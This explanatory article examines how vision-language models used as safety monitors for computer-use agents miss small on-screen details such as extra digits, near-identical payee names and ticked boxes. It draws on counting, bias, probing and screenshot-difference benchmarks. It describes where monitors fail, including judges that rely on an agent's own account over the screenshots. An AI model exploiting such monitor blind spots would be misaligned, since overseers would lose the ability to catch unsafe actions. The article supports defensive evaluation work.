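# Small-detail visual failures in vision-language models used as action monitors

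## What a visual action monitor receives and decides

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers use VLMs to build computer-use agents, which operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking, typing or running commands. These agents can fill in forms, book flights and pay bills, but they can also send money to the wrong person. Developers may therefore add a second model as an action monitor, which examines an agent's action, or a scene in front of a camera, and decides whether to flag it as unsafe. When the evidence is an image, the monitor is often also a VLM.

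VLMs describe a picture as a whole fairly well but are less reliable about small things in it. Anthropic's *Vision*, the image guide for its Claude models, lists counting as a known limitation, especially with large numbers of small objects. OpenAI's guide lists a similar limitation and another for small text. This matters for a monitor because an unsafe action may differ from a safe one only in a small detail, meaning a visual fact that determines whether the action is safe but occupies little of the image or differs little from the harmless case.

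Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Harlow Joinery an invoice of $480.00. The agent fills in the bank's payment page and is about to click "Pay now". The amount field reads 4800.00 because the agent typed an extra zero. The recipient field reads "Harlew Joinery", a different payee that the bank's autocomplete offered. A box labelled "save as default" is also ticked, because the bank's site ticks it unless the customer removes the tick. If the agent clicks, the user will send ten times the amount owed to the wrong payee, and the next payment might well go there too. Yet the page looks almost exactly like the correct one, and the agent would click the same button on either.

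The three faults call for different abilities. The amount is a matter of counting: every digit is familiar, and what counts is how many zeros stand before the decimal point. Catching the wrong recipient takes fine discrimination, telling an "o" from an "e" in a name that is otherwise identical, with the correct spelling available in the user's instruction. The ticked box is an anomaly. The user never mentioned it, so the instruction gives the monitor nothing to compare it with, and the monitor has to pick it out unprompted and work out that it has consequences. (A monitor whose instructions include "check every tick box" has an easier job, but then somebody had to think of tick boxes beforehand.)

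### From screenshot to answer

*Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026), a study of how image resolution affects VLMs, describes image processing as a sequence: the system preprocesses the image, cuts it into tokens, and passes it through a vision encoder and a projection to a language model, which produces the answer. Suppose the payment page fills a 4K display, so the screenshot measures 3840 by 2160 pixels, and the tick box is 24 pixels wide.

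The first step is usually to shrink the image. A VLM cuts each image into visual tokens, typically squares of about 28 to 32 pixels a side, and accepts only a limited number of them. According to Anthropic, recent Claude models accept at most 4,784 tokens per image, and a 4K image is reduced to 2576 by 1449 pixels. The tick box is then about 16 pixels wide, a little over half the width of a token. Screenshots that a developer returns through Anthropic's computer-use tool are an exception, since the interface rejects oversized ones and the developer has to shrink them.

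With OpenAI's models, the image size depends on a detail setting. At "high", GPT-6 Astra has a budget of 2,500 tokens, each covering a 32-by-32-pixel square, which would reduce the screenshot to roughly 2,100 pixels across and the tick box to about 13. At "original", the model receives the screenshot at full size, which takes 8,160 of these squares and is billed as about 9,800 tokens after a multiplier of 1.2. OpenAI recommends "original" for computer use and small-object detection. The default is full size on GPT-6 Astra but "high" on the older GPT-5.4, so two monitors with identical instructions can receive the same page at different resolutions.

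The model then cuts the image into square patches. Many models start with a finer grid than the final tokens and merge neighbouring patches later. *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well VLMs read long texts rendered as images, reports that Qwen2.5-VL's patches are 14 pixels a side and Qwen3-VL's are 16, with four patches to a token in both. Other models merge more patches into each token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that combines each three-by-three block, and Google's *Vision understanding*, the guide to its open Gemma models, explains that Gemma 4 averages nine patches into one token. Gemma users choose a budget of between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image.

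The position of the grid does not depend on what is on the page. The tick box may fall inside one token together with part of its label, or be split among four tokens where their corners meet. Schild and de Melo point out that a model's performance can vary with where these boundaries fall, even when the picture's content stays the same.

The vision encoder, a neural network, then turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the patch and something of its surroundings. A smaller network converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), this smaller network also does the merging in Qwen3-VL, compressing each two-by-two block of encoder outputs into a single visual token. The resulting vectors then join the text in the language model's context. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, they enter it "like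 the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), a paper on how VLMs handle images of text. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. By this stage, the extra zero is a slight difference in one or two vectors among several thousand.

Finally, the language model processes the image vectors together with the text of the request and writes its answer one token at a time. "Flag" and "allow" are just words it can produce. Nothing in this process guarantees that the model inspects every part of the image. Schild and de Melo use the term "attention dilution" for cases where a long run of uninformative tokens draws attention weight away from the few that matter.

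### Three monitoring jobs

What accompanies the picture, and what has to come out at the end, depends on the job.

**Checking an action before it happens.** *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition of this task. The monitor receives the user's instruction, the run's history, the current screenshot and the proposed action, and must decide whether the action is misaligned before the agent carries it out. An aligned action must serve the user's own instruction, avoid unauthorised or undesired consequences, and plausibly contribute to the task. In the payment page example, clicking "Pay now" is a genuine attempt to pay the invoice, but it fails the condition on consequences, which the monitor has to predict from what is on the screen.

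The action itself rarely helps the monitor much. In Google's Computer Use tool, a click arrives as a pair of coordinates on a 1000-by-1000 grid with a short statement of intent, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." A safety system may add a decision to allow the action, require the user's confirmation, or block it. On the payment page, the coordinates would point at the "Pay now" button and the intent would be something like "pay the invoice", and both would be the same if the page were correct. The history is more informative, but not equally so for every detail. It would contain the typed characters "4800.00", perhaps only a click on a suggestion for the recipient, and nothing about the tick box, which the agent never touched.

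Some monitors also receive page structure, a text description of the screen that software exposes. For a web page, this may be the document object model, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. Another form is the accessibility tree, which programs supply to screen readers for blind users. Page structure gives an amount as text and marks a ticked box as "checked", so the monitor can read both without interpreting the image. But some programs don't expose a complete description, and if the description wasn't saved when a recording was made, it can't be recovered from the recording later.

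A monitor can also work without seeing the page. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a checking model in Google's browser that approves or rejects a proposed action based only on metadata about it, in order to keep hostile text on a web page away from the checker. Parker acknowledges that the checker has less context as a result. It therefore cannot catch a fault that does not appear in the metadata, however well it can interpret images. Chrome has another layer for such cases, in which the agent is supposed to stop and ask the user before completing a payment.

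**Judging a finished trajectory.** A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's screenshots, actions and stated reasoning in one run. A trajectory judge is a model that reads this record afterwards and gives a verdict, usually on whether the agent completed the task, which is related to whether it acted safely but is a different question. In the standard set-up of *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such judges, the model receives the last five screenshots with the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and returns success or fail. If the agent paid an invoice at step 12 of 20 and then filed the receipt, the payment page would not be among those five screenshots. The judge would have to rely on the agent's own account of the page, or on a later screen that happened to show the amount.

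A verifier that runs after an action can check the action's effects. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can inspect the machine afresh, read its files and databases, and answer "success", "fail" or "abstain". Such a verifier could look up the saved payee if it had access to where the bank keeps it, but it would run too late to stop the payment.

**Watching a camera feed.** The monitor receives a series of video frames and an instruction about what counts as dangerous. Qwen3-VL, for example, receives groups of frames, each preceded by a written timestamp. The monitor gets no proposed action with coordinates, no stated reasoning and no page structure. Because the frames share the available computing time, Google suggests that a lower resolution may suit individual frames. If a camera above a shop counter filmed the payment page on a terminal, and the operator chose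 Gemma's smallest token budget, 70 tokens would have to cover the entire counter, including the terminal. The monitor outputs an alarm tied to a specific moment, which is most useful while someone can still intervene.

### Counting the errors

Whatever the job, a monitor that must either flag or let pass can go wrong in two ways. Suppose that one checks 1,000 payments, 50 of them unsafe, with these results:

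| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe payments | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe payments | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe cases are. If only 5 payments in 1,000 were unsafe, precision would fall to about 4% at the same recall and false-alarm rate, or roughly one real problem in every 26 flags.

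Researchers use these terms differently, which makes scores easy to misread. Ning and colleagues treat a misaligned action as the positive class, as the table does with an unsafe payment. In *VeriCUA*, Sun and colleagues treat success as the positive class, so their "false positive" is a failed run that the verifier accepted, which the operator of a safety monitor would call a miss. The *OSReward* benchmark reports separate recall scores for successes and failures, and the score for failures is closer to recall in the table. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) uses recall for the fraction of target objects that a model locates in an image. A score of 0.9 there means that the model located nine in ten symbols, and does not directly measure how well it detects unsafe actions.

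### Four accounts of a miss

Suppose that the monitor lets the payment go through. There are four accounts of what went wrong:

- Models cannot make out such details reliably: *DiffSpot* (2026), which tests VLMs on pairs of nearly identical screenshots, finds that they "remain brittle on fine-grained visual perception", though the step from that test to a monitor is an inference.
- The image was sent badly: Shi and colleagues trace missed objects to too few visual tokens per object and to calls that must search and report too much, and here too the application to monitors is an inference.
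- The monitor misused what it had: in *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues find that judges' verdicts lean on the agent's own narrative far more than on the screenshots.
- The screen was not enough: the *VeriCUA* paper argues that a run can look successful while the stored result is wrong, so a verifier should check the machine's own records too.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the model cannot tell 480.00 from 4800.00 at any size, the operator needs a better model or a different kind of check. If the digits were too small, the same model would catch the error in an enlarged view of the amount field. Enlarging the field would help little if the monitor had read the extra zero but accepted the agent's statement that it had paid the right sum. If the page showed 480.00 while the bank recorded 4800.00, the monitor would have missed the error even if it had read the screen perfectly.

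## The case that models miscount and confuse similar shapes

The simplest explanation for a missed error is that VLMs make basic visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or confusing similar shapes. Since 2024, researchers have tested for these mistakes with pictures that most people could judge at a glance. None of the tests involves a monitor or an unsafe action, so any conclusion about monitoring drawn from them is an inference.

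### BlindTest and what has changed since

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, an early test of this kind inspired by eye exams. Its seven tasks need almost no knowledge of the world. Five ask a model to count the crossings of two lines, overlapping shapes, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, or the single-coloured routes between two stations on a simplified subway map. The other two ask it to tell whether two circles touch or overlap and to name the letter inside a red oval.

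Four leading models of the time were tested: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score on line crossings, 77.33%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the two-circle task, with 92.78% compared with 50% for guessing. Errors were most common where the shapes nearly touched. In the letter task, all four models could spell out the word underneath the oval but were unreliable about the oval's exact position, and when they named the wrong letter, it was often next to the right one.

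These scores are now out of date. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the BlindTest result of 58.07% with OpenAI's figure of 90% for its later models o3 and o4-mini, which could crop and enlarge parts of the image as they worked. Because both the model and its tools changed, the comparison doesn't show how well o3 would have done from a single look. A monitor that has to check every click may get only a single look, for reasons of cost and speed.

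### When the usual count overrides the picture

To build the VLMBias benchmark, Vo and colleagues took subjects familiar to the models, altered one countable element in each, and asked a neutral question such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The pictures include a puma with five legs, an Adidas shoe with four stripes and a Go board of the wrong size. Image generators and scripts produced the 1,392 test images, and people discarded any that were debatable or of poor quality.

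The five models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. They averaged 17.05% accuracy on the benchmark's altered pictures, and most of their wrong answers would have been correct for the original versions.

| What the pictures show | Correct | Expected wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Animals with one extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
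| Car and shoe logos with a changed element | 6.13% | 92.98% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi starting boards with one piece missing or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions, original and reversed | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids with one odd cell | 22.44% | 43.45% |
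| Average | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The optical illusions are yes-or-no questions, which a coin toss would get half right. Without them, average accuracy falls to about 11%.

Vo and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on what they already know about the subject. A VLM's language model has learned from text that pumas have four legs, so once the VLM recognizes a puma, "four" is a probable answer however many legs the picture shows. About nine in ten wrong answers were the usual answer for the subject, whereas a model that only counted badly would have made scattered errors, such as answering three on one picture and six on another.

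Changes to the pictures also indicate that expectation explains a good deal of the failure. When the researchers wrote the subject's name into the image, accuracy dropped by another 2 to 6 points. When they removed the background, leaving fewer clues to the subject, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14% and the share of expected wrong answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Some of that gain may have come from the picture being simpler. The models also miscount without the influence of expectation, since roughly half of the answers that moved away from the usual count moved to another wrong answer.

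The patterned grids are the closest thing in VLMBias to a software screen. The researchers invented them, so no model could have seen them in training. The number of dots or tally marks in each cell follows a regular pattern, except in one odd cell. For that cell, the models gave the count implied by the surrounding cells 43% of the time. A list of invoices or a column of tick boxes is also a regular pattern, and a monitor that makes the same error could misread one odd entry as matching its neighbours.

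Telling the models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on the image, improved accuracy marginally, and showing them examples of altered animals did not improve it. On some of the questions, longer reasoning raised accuracy to a peak of about 40%, but extending it further lowered accuracy. Cropping and zooming tools raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 23.18% to 25.08%, largely because it answered most questions without using them. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly. Models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36.02%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

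One of the questions is close to what a monitor has to decide. The researchers asked directly whether the picture showed the normal version, for example "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right on every original picture but on only 25.11% of the altered ones. If the altered pictures were unsafe payments, a monitor with these results would have a recall of about 25% and no false alarms. An operator who tested it only on normal cases would see a perfect score.

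Models differ in how much memory contributes to these errors. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 VLMs on 27 classic illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal because of the circles around them. They also altered the illusions to reverse the true answer, and made control pictures without the misleading surroundings. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the reversed ones. On the controls, its score fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, about half as far. GPT-5 therefore often missed the physical difference even when there was no illusion to remember, and missed it much more often when there was a familiar one. In the Qwen models, the illusion added nothing to the drop, which the researchers attributed to weak visual processing. In Claude Opus 4.1, they found that perception and memory competed, and accuracy depended on how strongly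 they had altered the picture. A fix that targets what a model expects to see might therefore help one monitor and do nothing for another.

### How errors grow with number and similarity

Many things on a screen have no usual count. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 10,800 computer-made images, each showing between 1 and 100 apples, butterflies, human figures or simplified versions of them on a white background. The models picked the number from a list of options, where a random guess would be right about 8% of the time. The four stronger models averaged 94.94% for one to four objects, 85.56% for 5 to 20 and 52.15% for 20 to 100. Above 50 objects, every model tended to answer too low. The larger quantities in the test were far apart (29, 46, 74 and 100), so a wrong choice there was off by many objects. When the stronger models erred, they missed by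 18 to 25 objects on average.

In the researchers' statistical analysis, the choice of model explained far more of the variation in accuracy than whether the objects were large, crowded, grey or reduced to plain dots. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger effect of appearance. It tested four open models with free-form answers on images of up to 50 objects. Most models were off by less than 10% on average when there were fewer than ten objects, and the errors grew quickly beyond 30. Stripes, checkerboards and concentric rings made the errors considerably larger. When asked in general terms to count the objects, the models gave the exact number in only 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the model and image type.

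The effect of similarity is harder to assess. *Can Current AI Models Count What We Mean, Not What They See?* (Nguyen, Huang and Hoai, 2025) introduced PairTally, a set of 681 photographs that each contain two kinds of object. The kinds are clearly different in about half of the photographs, such as mahjong tiles and poker chips, and variants of one thing in the rest, such as black and white peppercorns or long and short chillies. The researchers asked four mid-size open VLMs to count only one kind. Qwen2.5-VL's average error relative to the true count rose from 0.598 with different objects to 0.712 with similar ones, and the other three models' errors rose less.

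That is at most weak evidence that similar objects confuse VLMs, because the models scored so poorly. Guessing the same average number for every picture gave a relative error of 0.535 on the similar objects, lower than that of any of the four models. Nguyen and colleagues report that the VLMs often answered with numbers such as 36, 63 or 67 regardless of the picture. If a model isn't counting, its errors can't show whether similar objects make counting harder. Clearer evidence on similarity comes from the shape-matching tasks described below and from pairs of nearly identical screenshots, such as those in *DiffSpot*.

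A monitor seldom needs to count 70 objects. A payment page has one recipient, a handful of digits and a few tick boxes, so it is at the easy end of these tests. Even so, if a model judged each detail correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all of ten details right on only about 60% of pages. Digits are text, though, and the BlindTest models read printed words without trouble even when they misjudged shapes. Counting scores are therefore probably a better guide to how a monitor handles rows, icons and boxes than to how it reads an amount.

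Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests somewhat newer commercial models, whose results vary widely. Each model is given a grid of coloured squares and a key that assigns a number to each colour, and has to write out the numbers in order. The image is always 512 by 512 pixels, so grids with more squares have smaller ones. With three colours, guessing gets about 33% of the squares right.

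| Grid | GPT-5-mini: whole grid right | GPT-5-mini: squares right | Gemini 3 Flash: whole grid right | Gemini 3 Flash: squares right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 × 6 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 9 × 9 | 0.0% | 65.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| 12 × 12 | 0.0% | 41.5% | 69.7% | 99.2% |
| 20 × 20 | 0.0% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 87.8% |

GPT-5-mini goes from nearly perfect to useless between 36 and 81 squares. Gemini 3 Flash stays accurate on much larger grids before it fails too. An operator who tested a monitor on a page with few details would get little warning of such a drop on a busier one. But the task also requires a model to write many numbers in the right order, 81 of them for a 9-by-9 grid, which a monitor's verdict does not. Some of the errors come from losing the place while writing them down. In the two 8-billion-parameter open models that the researchers examined, accuracy declined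 from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which a model writes its answer.

### Lost or unreported

A wrong answer alone doesn't show where the detail was lost. The vision encoder may have failed to record the puma's fifth leg, or it may have recorded the leg and the language model left it out of the answer. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with a probe, a small program trained to read a fact from the model's internal activity.

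The standard version is a linear probe. At any chosen point inside a VLM, the data takes the form of vectors. The researchers run many pictures through the model and save the vector *h* that each produces at that point. For every possible answer *c*, say every number of legs, they then fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* and compute a score:

score(*c*) = *w*(*c*) · *h* + *b*(*c*)

The dot means multiplying each number in the vector by its own weight and adding the products. The probe's answer is the one with the highest score. Fitting the probe doesn't change the VLM. If the probe also gives correct answers for pictures that weren't used to fit it, the vector must contain the fact.

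The formula is deliberately simple because a more powerful probe might learn to count legs itself, while a weighted sum can only pick out information the vector already holds in a simple form. A successful probe still shows only that the information is available, and the model may never use it.

Vo and colleagues ran linear probes on the vision encoders of VLMs. The probes reached 95.26% accuracy at counting legs, while the five VLMs they tested were right about 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on their coloured grids with a small convolutional network, which is somewhat more powerful than a linear probe. The network recovered every square of a 32-by-32 grid from the encoders of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, but Qwen3-VL's written answers were already close to guessing on a 12-by-12 grid.

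The encoders do lose some details. In a 32-by-32 grid, each square fills one of the encoder's 16-pixel patches. In a 64-by-64 grid, four squares share a patch, and the probes' accuracy fell to between 55% and 73%, depending on the model. Squares that crossed a patch boundary were harder to recover than squares inside a single patch, and each encoder did worse at certain fixed positions in the image. The tick box on the payment page is 13 to 16 pixels wide after shrinking, about the size of one patch, so it would be close to the limit of what the encoders preserve. A thin tick is also a fainter signal than a solid coloured square.

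These probes read the encoder's output before the VLM merges neighbouring patches into visual tokens, so the merging could still destroy the detail. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-VL-32B after this merging, inside its language model. They showed the model small Go boards with up to 20 black stones among white ones, each drawn to fill exactly one token. The model's stated counts became unreliable above about five stones and were almost never right by 15. But a linear probe stayed above 99% accuracy through the first 40 layers of the language model and declined only mildly after that.

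This result is a little weaker than it sounds because the model evidently encodes every stone, but the adding happens outside it. The probe classifies each token by whether it contains a black stone, and the researchers' formula then adds up the classifications. Pang and colleagues also caution that real scenes, where objects overlap and vary, may cause perception errors that neat boards do not.

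*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) examines how four open models of up to 8 billion parameters count objects in pictures containing one to nine of them. The researchers trained separate probes on the vector of the last text token, just before the model answers, to predict the true count, the count the model was about to state, and whether that stated count would be wrong. Most types of probe recovered the true count well, and did so in earlier layers than those where the stated count was clearest. The probes for the true and stated counts relied on largely different directions in the vector, which fits the idea that the right number is present but the answer draws on something else.

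To test whether the model could use the true count, El-Shangiti and colleagues altered the vector of one small model, InternVL2-1B, as it ran. They pushed the vector away from the direction of the wrong number and towards that of the right one. On the set of pictures with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, whereas pushes in random directions had no effect or lowered it. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the pushes changed the model's answers. The method can't serve as a remedy because the researchers had to know the right number to choose the direction, and even then the model was wrong more than half the time.

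The evidence favours the view that VLMs often encode details they fail to report, provided the details are about the size of an image patch or larger. This evidence comes from open models and mostly from tidy artificial images. Outsiders can't probe the internals of commercial models, so it is unknown whether a monitor built on one fails for the same reason.

### Names for shapes

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that VLMs compare things by naming them, which could explain why a detail can be there but missing from the answer. For example, a VLM shown a star and asked to find it among four shapes in a second picture turns both stars into the word "star" and matches the words. If a shape has no name, the VLM has no word to match.

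Researchers tested how well vision-language models match ten common shapes and a set of random closed curves, which they call squiggles. Qwen3-VL-8B found the matching common shape 99.7% of the time and the matching squiggle 57.1% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. When the researchers instead compared the model's internal vectors for the marked squiggle and the four candidates, the most similar candidate was the right one 86.1% of the time. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on squiggles to 37.7%, because it described the curves in words that didn't fit them and then relied on those descriptions. In photographs, the models also matched parts of objects better when the part had a common name, such as a bicycle pedal, than when it had none, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame.

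In the most telling experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B to answer the question "What is the name of this object?" with an arbitrary name for each squiggle. The training did not include comparing shapes across two pictures, but the model's accuracy at matching squiggles still rose from 29.0%. It reached 62.8% when the names were random strings of characters, 70.2% when they were human names such as John, and 86.0% when they were words for ordinary objects such as "cup". Gemma 3 4B also improved with all three kinds of name, but it gained most from the random strings.

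Names were sufficient for matching shapes, but not necessary. When Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on the matching task itself, with 1,000 pairs of pictures, it reached 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity. It also improved by 16 points at matching faces and did well on simple mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. The model had no names for any of these shapes, so it must have learned to compare them more directly.

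By this account, models should be less likely to miss on-screen details that have names, such as a ticked box or the "o" and "e" that distinguish Harlow from Harlew. They should be more likely to miss details that may not have names, such as an unlabelled icon, a slightly different shade or a slider in an unusual position. But a missing name can't explain every failure, because models also fail to answer "five" when counting the legs of a five-legged dog.

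### What each answer means for a monitor

If the encoder loses the detail, instructions and extra reasoning can't recover it, so the operator has to send a better image. A sharper image may not help if the model has the detail but fails to report it. In VLMBias, image size made little difference to accuracy. The operator has other options for this second kind of failure, but each has a weakness.

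Training is the best-supported remedy. The matching experiment needed only 1,000 examples, and the skill carried over to shapes the model had never seen. However, training requires access to the model's weights or a provider that offers image training. The experiment also did not include training on tick boxes or payee names.

Telling the monitor what to look for is easier, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. The experiment with invented names taught the model the names through training, which is different from mentioning them in a request. Sengupta and colleagues varied only the request. More specific descriptions of the objects mostly improved counts on images with patterned backgrounds, but often made them worse when the objects themselves were patterned. In that case, Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 24% exact answers with a general request to about 13% with the most detailed one. Asking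 a monitor to check each tick box may well help, but the operator would have to test it.

Reading the monitor's internal activity is the most speculative option. El-Shangiti and colleagues used their error probe to decide when to ask a model again, telling it that its previous answer was definitely wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average and by 15.6 at most. In the case with the largest gain, asking again about every picture worked slightly better than using the probe, so the probe mainly saved computing time and, in some of the smaller models, kept right answers from being overturned. The probe was also weaker on the Qwen3-VL models, which made fewer errors for it to learn from. A good monitor would pose the same problem, since it would make few mistakes.

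A model's expectations can also cause errors. The models in VLMBias did worst when a familiar thing was slightly wrong, and a monitor has to catch slightly wrong versions of familiar pages. A natural inference is that a monitor biased toward the normal case is least reliable when the case is abnormal. The user's instruction could make this worse, because reading "pay Harlow Joinery $480.00" creates a strong expectation of what the page will show. The instruction also gives the monitor the correct values to compare against, and none of these tests measures which effect is stronger. An operator concerned about this could have the model transcribe the recipient and amount without seeing the instruction, then use ordinary software to compare the transcription with the user's request. This would not help with the tick box, which is not covered by the instruction.

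## The case that models overlook small changes on a screen

Researchers have also tested VLMs on screenshots, which are closer to a bank's payment page than five-legged pumas and coloured grids are. The most controlled of these tests is *DiffSpot*, from May 2026. In each item, a model gets two screenshots of a web page, taken before and after a possible change, and must say what is different. *DiffSpot* argues that agents and design tools need this skill because they must verify which part of a screen changed after an action, and how.

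### One edit to the code

Real websites rarely supply pairs of screenshots that differ in one small way, and people who label differences by hand tend to pick the striking ones. DiffSpot therefore generates the differences with software. It starts with real web pages, each rewritten by a language model as a self-contained file, and changes one style property of one element. For example, it squares off a button's corners by replacing the code for "rounded" with the code for "not rounded".

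The 13 properties cover type (weight, size, letter spacing, line height and wording), colour (shade, opacity and the direction of a gradient), layout (position, padding and the alignment of a row) and shape (outline colour and corner rounding). Each change comes in three sizes. In 16-pixel text, the easy version of a letter-spacing change moves neighbouring letters about three pixels closer or further apart, and the hard version moves them about one. The easy version of a wording change alters five or more characters, and the hard version alters one.

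An edit to the code may have no visible effect because another style rule overrides it. Or wider letters may push a word onto a new line and shift everything below, which would make the change easy to notice. To exclude such cases, the software gets the edited element's rectangle from the browser and compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel. It keeps the pair only if something inside the rectangle changed and everything outside stayed the same.

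The researchers selected 100 passing pairs for each combination of property and size, or 3,900 in total. They added 500 unchanged pairs by rendering the same code twice.

### What the models found

The researchers gave 13 VLMs the screenshots at their original size of 1280 by 800 pixels. They told the models only that a change "may have been made", because telling a model that something has changed encourages it to invent differences. They asked for every visible difference, however small, and warned against guessing. A separate language model compared each answer with the record of the edit. It accepted any description of the right effect, such as "thicker text", and did not penalise extra wrong claims about a changed pair. Three people reviewed 477 of its verdicts, and the majority agreed with 97.1% of them.

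| Model | Recall, easy | Recall, medium | Recall, hard | Recall, all | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5% | 38.9% | 22.7% | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2% | 36.4% | 18.6% | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 32.5% | 18.2% | 34.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 30.5% | 21.8% | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-397B | 45.1% | 31.5% | 13.7% | 30.1% | 3.4% |
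| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 30.1% | 17.3% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 1.2% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.5% | 17.6% | 9.3% | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.6V | 17.0% | 10.9% | 5.5% | 11.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking | 16.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 9.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | 14.5% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 9.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 4.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

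Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, missed about three in five changes, and every model found less than 23% of the hard ones. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct raised no false alarms because they hardly reported anything. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were also cautious but more useful. Each found about 31% of the changes and reported a nonexistent one in only 2 of the 500 unchanged pairs.

Recall depended heavily on the type of change. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0% of changes to row alignment, which move several items at once. Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of wording changes, and Kimi K2.5 found 58.3% of opacity changes. But no model found more than 26.7% of gradient changes. The median model found 13.3% of changes in corner rounding and 4.0% of those in line height. The kind of website mattered much less, with average recall ranging from 18.2% on entertainment sites to 25.3% on portfolio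 sites.

### Why the size of a change did not predict the misses

Across the 13 properties, average recall had almost no correlation with the average share of the page's pixels that changed (−0.08). The researchers also compared recall with the distance between image embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a picture, and found a correlation of +0.06. The embeddings came from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, so two pictures that suit the same caption get similar numbers.

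Reversing a gradient recolours a large area, yet the models rarely mentioned it. They often reported new wording, which affects few pixels, because they can read. Embeddings predicted what the models would report no better than the size of the change did, since a caption that fits a page before a styling change usually still fits it afterwards. DiffSpot concludes that whether a model reports a change depends on whether it can perceive and name the property that changed. This agrees with the evidence from Shahgir and colleagues that VLMs compare things by naming them. But DiffSpot scores only the final answers, so it can't distinguish changes a model failed to see from changes it saw but didn't report.

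Size still matters within a single property, because every model found fewer of the hard changes, which are smaller versions of the easy ones. The two correlations only compare properties with one another, and 13 data points are too few to reliably detect a moderate relationship.

### How far this carries over to monitoring

Most of DiffSpot's changes are irrelevant to a monitor, which could rightly ignore a square corner on the "Pay now" button. The best overall recall of 40.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many unsafe actions a monitor would catch. Some styling changes do matter, since a faded button is often disabled, but the wording changes are the closest match to the payment page. Changing "Harlow" to "Harlew" substitutes one character, which is the hard version of a wording change. Claude Opus 4.7's 70.3% is an average over all three sizes of wording change, so it may well have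 done worse on single characters.

DiffSpot's task was also easier than monitoring in that its models were asked to find differences and had a second screenshot to compare with. The monitor on the payment page has the user's instruction, but no picture of the page filled in correctly. However, DiffSpot's models had to find and describe the change, which is harder than only flagging the action, as a monitor does.

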